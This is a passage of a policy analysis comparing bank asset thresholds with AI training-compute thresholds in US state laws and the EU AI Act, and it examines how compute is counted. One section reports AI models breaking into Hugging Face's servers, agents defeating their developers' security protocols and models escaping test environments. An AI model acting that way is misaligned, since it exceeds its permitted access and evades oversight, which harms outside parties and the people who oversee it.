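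In 2018 Congress raised the main asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules should apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed's 2019 "tailoring rule" then created four categories with increasingly strict requirements, based on total assets and on indicators of risk such as reliance on short-term funding. Using data from 2016 to 2023, Siedlarek and Wang (2026) found less bunching below $50 billion after the change and new bunching below $100 billion and $250 billion. Banks still responded to the thresholds, even though spreading the requirements across several of them had made the increase at each one smaller.

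This is strong evidence that the banks were avoiding costs. If bankers had stayed below $50 billion because they took it as a guide to the proper size of a bank, the bunching should have lasted longer, since the figure was still familiar in banking after 2018. The result at $250 billion is less certain than the others because few American banks are near that size.

### Silicon Valley Bank

A size limit can also influence bank supervisors. When the law puts a bank in a category with lighter rules, supervisors may expect less of it and hesitate to act on problems they still have the power to address. This could happen even if no bank adjusted its size to avoid a rule. Similarly, an AI regulator might pay too little attention to models below a compute threshold even if no developer limited its training compute to stay below it.

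The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on 10 March 2023 is the main case in the argument over whether banks stay below a size limit. SVB had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, and many came from technology companies backed by venture capital. When the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities, depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

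Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It blamed SVB's managers first. It also found that supervisors had failed to see how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did find, and that the tailoring rule and a shift in supervisory policy had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision.

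Without the changes, SVB would have faced stricter requirements for managing liquidity, according to the Federal Reserve. Bank Reg Blog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* explains that before 2019, banks above $50 billion had to meet at least a reduced version of the liquidity coverage ratio, set at about 70 per cent of the full standard. The ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the withdrawals it could face in a month of stress. The review concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient, in a passage quoted by Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

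The evidence about supervisors' expectations is less direct. According to the Federal Reserve, staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, describes a letter that supervisors sent as SVB approached $100 billion, the threshold for stricter standards. In it, they rated SVB's management "Satisfactory" but raised several significant concerns, some about the basics of managing credit risk, that could have justified a lower rating. This is what one would expect if supervisors relax below a threshold, but they may have been equally lenient with banks above it.

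Critics dispute the role of the 2018 law. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* instead blames inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes a different argument, that the enhanced standards cover a fairly narrow set of issues and that ordinary supervision was more likely to catch problems like SVB's. It also describes how the failures of SVB and Signature Bank challenge one defense of the higher $250 billion line, that banks of this size did not threaten the financial system. SVB was below that line, but the two failures raised fears of a general run, and the government stepped in to guarantee the banks' uninsured deposits.

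Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, complained in 2023 that the review was the work of one board member and that the rest of the board had not reviewed it before publication. She later commissioned another review from the consulting firm Starling and presented its preliminary findings in September 2026. According to Liezel Once's *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026), those findings attributed the delays to a culture in which examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to act wrongly. Supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, and Bowman said the tailoring policy had not caused the delays.

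Both reviews had sponsors with a stake in the answer. Barr's staff finished their review in under seven weeks and warned that a longer one might reach different conclusions. Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes, and senators complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed those changes. When Bowman announced Starling's findings, the Fed withheld the full report.

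The timing gives Bowman's side some support. SVB had passed $100 billion and moved to the Fed's group for large banks by March 2022, so lenient treatment below that line cannot directly explain the delays that followed, although the bank was still below $250 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026), supervisors issued 54 formal findings between 2019 and the failure, but they concentrated on governance and procedures, and none of the findings required the bank to deal with its core financial risks.

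But Starling's explanation does not rule out an effect of the size limit. Examiners who already think inaction is safer for them would probably be especially receptive to a policy of lighter treatment for mid-sized banks. A single bank failure cannot show how much that mattered. A better test would compare supervisors' findings at banks with similar risks just above and just below a limit, though this would still be difficult because some banks below the limit would have chosen to stay there.

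### Raising and indexing the lines

Despite the dispute over SVB, the Fed is planning to raise its thresholds again so that tougher standards start at a larger bank size, Berry (2026) reported in October in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Fed was also developing a proposal to index the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years. Some have not changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). As prices rise and the economy grows, a bank can cross a fixed threshold without becoming riskier or larger relative to other banks. The Fed cannot by itself change thresholds set by Congress, such as the one at $250 billion. In September, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) described a bill from Senator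 Katie Britt of Alabama to index bank thresholds.

Indexing adjusts a threshold for growth but keeps the judgment behind the original number. The legal scholar Todd Zywicki argues in a 2026 paper for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) that poorly calibrated thresholds often take the place of regulatory reasoning, and an automatic adjustment does not supply that reasoning. Indexing also leaves in place the jump in requirements at the threshold. If the index rose by 3 per cent a year, a $10 billion threshold would reach about $11.6 billion after five years, and a bank with $9.9 billion in assets would have a new reason to delay growing past $10 billion until the threshold rose.

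## The 10^26 line in American law

The same threshold, 10^26 operations, appears in almost all American AI law, whereas policymakers set the size limits in American banking law one at a time and ended up with many different figures. Since October 2023, a president, the Department of Commerce and the legislatures of three states have each attached duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order that introduced the number, and his administration withdrew the Commerce rule, but 10^26 is now in the statutes of California, New York and Illinois.

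### A stopgap in an executive order

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planned to train, a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. They also had to share their safety test results. The order required the Department of Commerce to define which models were covered and to keep the definition up to date. Until the department issued a definition, the requirements applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Three states have since adopted this temporary threshold.

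The order did not explain the figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^26 was the next power of ten. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that no model on the market had crossed that threshold, and argues that neither this definition nor the later ones have a strong technical basis. Perhaps the drafters only wanted a line just above every existing model, which they could draw without knowing how much computation makes a model dangerous.

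The order also set other thresholds that have received less attention. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The order also covered any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second and was networked at more than 100 gigabits a second. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules that kept the 10^26 threshold for models.

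Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first model known to have passed 10^26, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out the following month.

### SB 1047 and the veto

By then, a California bill had already borrowed the number. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, build in a means of shutting their models down and submit to outside audits. It applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations, in the same words as the executive order, and that cost more than $100 million to train. It also copied the order's definition of a computing cluster, including the networking speed of 100 gigabits per second. Such a specific detail is unlikely to match by coincidence, so Wiener's drafters must have worked from the text of the order.

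California added the cost condition itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used it to reassure critics, writing that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million in computing power and that only the legislature could change this. The compute threshold was easier to change, because *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* let a state agency set a new one from 2027, with the original definition in force until the agency acted.

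In practice, the cost condition would probably have decided which models the bill covered. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, then $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the price of computing halved, it would buy nearly 2.9 × 10^26. The bill would have raised its dollar amounts each year with inflation, while computing for AI has tended to get cheaper, so the compute threshold in effect would have risen every year without any judgment that larger models had become safer.

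Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the risks the model poses. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. The concern is that people will treat a threshold meant to select models for scrutiny as a judgment about which models are dangerous. He then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which advised against relying on training compute alone.

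A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which used the same 10^26 threshold in the same words but placed much lighter duties on developers. They had to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but no official would judge whether the plans were good enough. Newsom's change of position makes sense if he thought compute was too crude a measure for heavy duties but good enough for light ones, which is close to Heim and Koessler's argument, but it makes equal sense if compute was never his main objection.

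The Department of Commerce used the number again between the two bills, in its chip export framework of January 2025. Besides chips, the framework restricted exports of model weights, the learned values that make up a trained model, if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its developer had not made the weights public. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May, days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. In about fifteen months, officials and legislators had used 10^26 to trigger a notice to the government, a full safety regime and an export licence. A notice places little burden on a developer, so it could reasonably start at a lower level of compute than an export restriction. If each set of drafters had worked out the right level for its own purpose, at least one would probably have chosen a different number.

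### The numbers that moved in SB 53

SB 53 changed considerably in the legislature, and staff analyses describe the bill at two stages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill that applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. To avoid burdening small startups, the committee proposed limiting the law to companies that also had at least $100 million in annual revenue.

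By 11 September the revenue threshold was $500 million, according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The committee attributes these and other cuts to the concerns of the bill's opponents. Drafters had widened the definition of catastrophe by lowering the number of people killed or seriously injured from 100 to 50, though they had also added several exemptions to it. Some other numbers were unchanged, including the $1 billion damage threshold, the 15-day deadline for developers to report an incident, and 10^26.

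Either anchoring or the revenue threshold might explain why nobody changed the compute threshold. Companies with revenue below $500 million escaped the most demanding duties however much compute they used, so an opponent who wanted to protect smaller firms had more to gain by arguing about the revenue threshold. The largest developers expected to be covered at 10^26 or any figure near it, so they had little reason to care which figure the bill used.

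Two less visible changes made the compute line matter more. The July bill let the Attorney General redefine each year, by regulation, which developers it covered. The September bill only required the Department of Technology to send annual recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to act on them. Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 had all set 10^26 as a starting value that officials could revise, but the version Newsom signed did not give them that power.

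The other change narrowed which models a company must report on. In July, the line determined only which developers had to report, so a company that had trained one model above it had to report on all its general-purpose models. In September, the legislature excluded models below the line, so the same company now has to report only on those above it. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to.

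### New York, Illinois and a federal draft

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act used the 10^26 line, added a training cost threshold of $100 million and also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. The Center for Data Innovation reports that New York removed both additions in March 2026 and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, also match that language. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three state laws as a group, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

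| Measure | Compute line | Money test | Harm it is concerned with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations"; 10^23 for biological models | None | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health, with no figure |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Same words as the order | Training cost above $100 million | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage |
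| Chip export framework (January 2025, withdrawn May 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, for models with unpublished weights | None | Threats to national security, with no figure |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Same words as the order, counting fine-tuning and other later modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
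| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (June 2025) | 10^26 operations, or distillation from a covered model | Training cost above $100 million | Death or serious injury to 100 people, or $1 billion in damage |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | California's language | As in SB 53 | Mass casualties or billion-dollar damage |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | California's language | As in SB 53 | Mass casualties or billion-dollar damage |

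California's law uses the phrase "integer or floating-point operations," which is good evidence that its drafters copied the executive order, directly or through SB 1047. The longer phrase is unnecessary, since "operations" would cover both kinds, and the European Union's law mentions only floating-point operations.

### Why drafters kept the number

Drafters might have anchored on 10^26, or assumed that federal experts had a good reason for it. They might have wanted their law to match other governments' laws, or found it easier to reuse a definition than to write one. These explanations predict different things, and the record is detailed enough to compare them.

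Exact copying does not rule out anchoring, since a drafter whose own estimate had shifted to 2 × 10^26 might well round it to 10^26. But proposals for international treaties have set limits far from the American number, which their drafters certainly knew. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called in the same year for a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American threshold.

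That spread shows no obvious pull toward one number. But the comparison is imperfect, because a treaty of this kind bans training above its limit, while the state laws require paperwork, so the treaty authors were setting a limit for a different purpose. They also disagree about how near the danger is. Anchoring could still have narrowed the spread, but testing that would require proposals from authors who had never heard of 10^26. The treaty proposals are therefore evidence against a strong anchoring effect but don't rule out a weak one.

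The explanation that states trusted federal expertise has a different problem. If state drafters had relied on the reasoning behind the order, they should have kept the line just above the largest existing models, where the order put it. At a doubling every six months, training compute for the largest systems grew about 14-fold between October 2023 and September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, so a line in the same position would have been near 1.4 × 10^27. By July 2026, when Illinois's governor signed its law, it would have been near 4.5 × 10^27. The states instead kept 10^26, even after Newsom's veto message and his own experts had both criticised reliance on compute. Some legislators may have believed that the number had a scientific basis, but those who followed the debate had been given reasons to doubt it.

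The most direct evidence is for coordination, which California wrote into law. The California Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards when it makes its annual recommendations. It must also align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The July analysis of the bill mentions a duty to consider other thresholds but not a duty to align with them.

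New York's amendments support the same conclusion. The legislature had already debated and passed its own definition, but the state replaced it with California's. A developer that operates in both states would much rather check one definition than two. Drafting convenience cannot explain the change, since keeping the existing text would have been easier.

California's revenue threshold had no federal precedent and no claim to scientific authority, and it reached $500 million only in the last weeks of negotiation in Sacramento. New York still adopted it within about six months. The spread of 10^26 can likewise be explained without assuming that states had special respect for the number or the people who chose it. They were adopting California's law as a package that included 10^26.

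Coordination explains less well why California first adopted 10^26. When Wiener's staff drafted SB 1047 in early 2024, no other state had a similar law to match. They also copied the federal definition of a computing cluster down to the gigabit figure, which no company would have needed to be identical across laws. Reusing the federal text saved them work and gave them a ready answer to anyone who asked where the number came from. Drafting convenience therefore best explains how the threshold entered state law, and coordination best explains why it stayed and spread.

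The 10^26 threshold can persist without anybody reconsidering it. California took it from a federal order, the House draft matches the states, and if Congress enacted that draft, California's own law would direct state officials to align with it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers California's choices in implementing SB 53 important for AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. That influence gives California a reason to examine the threshold carefully, but it also gives other governments a reason to wait and copy California's decision.

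### The Hugging Face break-in and California's review

SB 53 faced its first large test about six months after it took effect. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, two of OpenAI's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One model was public and the other was unreleased, according to an August analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

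A break-in that injured nobody would fall outside most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, however much compute the models had used. A developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must report other harm if a catastrophic risk has materialized, which requires more than 50 people to be killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

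The July 2025 version of the bill also counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which would probably have covered an intrusion into another company's servers. The legislature removed those words while narrowing the bill to satisfy its opponents. SB 1047 would have gone further, requiring a report within 72 hours when a model's unrequested behaviour raised the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been hurt. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

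The episode gives some evidence that officials can take an incident seriously even when it doesn't meet the legal threshold for reporting. In September, Newsom issued a new order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. He also asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws. But the Hugging Face break-in was national news. A threshold is more likely to reduce attention to incidents that nobody outside the company hears about, which are the ones a reporting law is meant to reveal.

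California published the resulting review on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists its main proposals, which would replace much of the light-touch approach. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and make companies report more kinds of incident. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

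The governor's office cites as background dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Its proposals do not include a new compute line. Standards for every company would make the line less important, because developers below it would also have duties. The state would still need a way to choose which models to examine most closely, and it currently uses 10^26. The Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to submit its first recommendations on whether to change the line.

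### Frontier models below the frontier line

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these were frontier models in the ordinary sense, among the most capable in the world, but California's SB 53 does not classify them as frontier models. Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework if any Claude model has exceeded the threshold, but the law does not require it to publish transparency reports for models below the threshold or to report incidents involving them.

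California counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification to an earlier model, as well as the main training run. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the line although neither stage reaches it alone. A developer therefore has some room to choose where to stop, and it is fair to ask whether Anthropic's models bunch just below the threshold, as economists found that banks do just below $10 billion in assets.

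McCandlish's statement can't show that by itself, because "less than 10^26" covers 9.5 × 10^25 and 10^25 equally well. Anthropic also didn't publish totals for each model, and outside estimates are much too rough. If an estimate may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a model estimated at 9 × 10^25 may have used anything from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26. Errors that large would hide a real cluster of models within 10% of the line, and a cluster that did appear might only reflect how the estimators rounded.

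Improvements in efficiency would put capable models below the line regardless of the law. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, a developer that needed 10^26 FLOP for a model in early 2025 could match it with about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and about 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. The Center for Data Innovation adds that a developer can distil or compress a large model into a smaller one that keeps much of its ability. A company that sells models in several sizes will also often release more small ones than large ones, so "most" of its models may be much smaller than its biggest.

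The incentive to stay below 10^26 is also weak compared with the one banks faced at $10 billion. A developer already covered by SB 53 that keeps one more model under the line avoids only a transparency report, and it can meet that requirement with a system card, a document describing a model and its tests that leading developers usually publish anyway. The maximum penalty is $1 million, while the computation for a single training run of 10^26 operations costs perhaps $70 million. It would be odd for a company to accept a weaker model for so little benefit. The incentive could be stronger for a developer that has never crossed the line, since its first crossing would bring it under the law, and for any developer if California attached the review's heavier duties to the same number.

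Anthropic's own policy position also suggests that it was not avoiding the threshold. It supported SB 53 in 2025, and McCandlish said it had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. A company keeping its models just under 10^26 to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for a threshold ten times lower. Anthropic may have a commercial reason for the proposal, since a lower threshold would also cover competitors that publish less than it does, but that would still be a reason to want the rule.

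The disclosure damages the case for the threshold more than it damages Anthropic. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a threshold meant for a handful of systems could soon cover a great many. Meanwhile, some of the most capable models already fall below it. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered but exempt more of the strongest efficient ones, while lowering it to 10^25 would cover more of those but increase the total further.

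Changing the threshold would at least let researchers look for bunching, provided that developers had to report their compute totals. Suppose California adopted 10^25. If developers are avoiding the threshold, a new cluster should appear just below 10^25, and the totals for much larger models should stay where they were. If efficiency is the explanation, totals should keep changing smoothly across both 10^25 and 10^26.

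## The European Union's 10^25 line and the rules for counting

The European Union already uses 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that Anthropic has proposed for the United States. A developer whose general-purpose model exceeds it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so developers have a stronger reason to care whether their models exceed the European threshold.

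Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test for these before a model exists, so the article presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. That number stays fixed even though the capabilities needed to meet the definition rise as the best models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the most advanced in 2023. By February 2025 Grok 3 had used at least eight times as much, yet the smaller model is still presumed to be among the most advanced.

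### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the line or the developer knows that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well ahead, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for developers to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. A developer whose estimate falls below the line has to keep counting, since later fine-tuning could push the model over it.

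When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because the developer would still have to maintain those safeguards. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

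When officials judge such a case, they will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25, so a developer at 1.2 × 10^25 has a better case than one at 10^26. This is reasonable to the extent that compute indicates ability, but it uses a threshold meant for sorting models as a scale for measuring them. The legal question is how a model compares with the most advanced ones, so it would be better to compare its compute with that of the largest recent training run than with a number chosen in 2023.

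The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so staying below 10^25 does not guarantee lighter treatment. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces, begin with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the training data and the compute. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Officials must notice a model and build a case before designating it, whereas the presumption applies automatically, so an office with limited staff will probably spend most of its time on models above the line.

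### Why 10^25

The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models. This explains the threshold's purpose but not why it is 10^25 rather than 5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) observes that neither the European nor the American policy justified its number.

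GPT-4 may have influenced the choice of 10^25 FLOP, but the evidence is circumstantial. European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release and just after Google announced Gemini Ultra. Later estimates put the training compute of the two models at about 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and 10^25 is the power of ten just below both. That fits the aim of capturing the leading models, but it does not show that the drafters started from an estimate for GPT-4.

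The European Union set its line at 10^25 rather than adopting the American 10^26, although President Biden had signed his order only about six weeks earlier. It evidently chose a lower figure because it wanted to regulate the current generation of models, while the American line was meant for the next one.

### The 10^23 and one-third rules

The Commission has since added more numbers, including one for identifying general-purpose models. The Act places lighter duties on the developers of all such models, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. But it defines these models only by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, which small developers would find hard to check. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat a model as probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate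 language, or images or video from text.

This number came from a different one in the Act, whose preamble associates general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. Officials looked at eight models of roughly that size and estimated the compute behind most of them with a standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process it and four to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The eight estimates ran from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, so 10^23 is a rounded summary of what developers were doing. The American order uses the same threshold for biological models, for unrelated reasons.

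The Commission had proposed 10^22 in its consultation draft, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes. It raised the figure tenfold within three months, after deciding that some of its examples were research models from academic and non-profit groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover. Publishing a number evidently did not stop officials from changing it when its basis looked wrong. But the draft was not binding, while changing 10^25 requires a formal legal act. That difference, rather than anchoring, could explain why 10^25 has lasted longer.

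The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same extra text takes more operations. If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The 10^25 line, which is meant to identify the most advanced models, therefore also helps determine who is responsible for a modified one.

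### A company that fine-tunes a model

Suppose a company that sells software to hospitals starts from an open model with 70 billion parameters, which the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, that training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk line. The company's limit is a third of that total, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of medical text takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the limit, so the company does not become a provider. It would need to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the limit.

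Now suppose the original developer never disclosed how much text it used, and the company can't estimate it. The company's limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^22, and the same fine-tuning exceeds it. The company must now document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the added data and publish a summary of those data, although the medical model is identical. The substitute limit is about 60 times stricter here, and the company takes on these duties because another developer withheld information. In the Commission's defence, the duties cover only the modification, and a company that can make a reasonable estimate doesn't need the substitute.

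The one-third figure is also only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can cause such a change, for example by undoing a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed a third at present, so almost every company that checked only this figure would conclude that it had no duties.

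### What developers must count

Hooker warned in 2024 that laws had left the counting of FLOP so vague that developers could easily exploit the gaps. The Commission's guidelines settle many of the details:

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning by the developer | Yes |
| Generating training data that are not public, including data the developer discards | Yes |
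| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training a larger model that serves as the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |
| Answering users' questions after release | No, since the total covers work before deployment |

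Pistillo and Villalobos list fine-tuning and distillation among the gaps in compute thresholds. The Commission has narrowed the gap for fine-tuning, but the one-third rule does not fully close it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The first company's model is below the 10^25 line. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the one-third indicator it is not a provider. Neither company has the heavier duties unless the Commission treats the change as significant anyway.

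Distillation leaves a wider gap. A developer might use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, 2 × 10^24 to generate text with it and 3 × 10^24 to train a small model to imitate it. The small model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although the small model owes much of its ability to the larger training run. The Commission regards whatever a developer does after the main run as further development of the same model, which may cover a small model distilled by the same company. It can also designate a distilled model that proves capable enough.

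Developers' estimates also only need to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in their best judgement, so a reported 9 × 10^24 could mean an actual total of as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Such a margin is hard to avoid when developers estimate the total in advance, but it would make bunching just below 10^25 difficult to detect even if every developer published its figures.

### Whether compute predicts danger

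Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argues that compute would predict risk poorly even if the counting improved, because better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. She adds that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, occur in models far below 10^25. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) also questions whether more compute means more risk, though Cohere has a commercial interest in the answer.

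Comparing parameters overstates the case, because the law counts operations. If one model is 22 times smaller than another but is trained on four times as much text, their compute differs less than sixfold. The harms Hooker mentions are also mostly not the ones the threshold is meant to address. Heim and Koessler reply that she neglects the threshold's function as a filter, and they think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. A filter can rank many models wrongly and still be useful, as long as few dangerous ones fall below the line.

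But more of them will as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, so their defence depends on regulators doing so. The Act also sets a higher standard than they do. According to *Recital 111*, part of its preamble, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, whereas Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the Act's original approach, which was technologically neutral and considered the context in which people use a system.

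The philosopher Toby Ord argues that training thresholds leave out the computation spent when a model is used. A model given hours to work on a problem may solve it when a minute would not have been enough, with no change in its training total. Adding this computation to the threshold would be impractical, because a developer cannot know in advance how much its customers will buy. Because the computation costs money each time, it benefits a well-funded attacker more than a casual one. Evaluators can allow for it by giving a model plenty of computation during tests, but the developer of a model below 10^25 may have no legal duty to run those tests.

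Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning and similar work after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, while typically adding only about 1 per cent to the total. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, though its official total would rise only to about 2.02 × 10^24. They would exclude this compute from the count, partly because the research linking compute to performance covers only the main run, but the EU includes it. The EU's choice looks better now that developers use much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, but counting the operations still misses most of the improvement.

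### How many models will exceed the line

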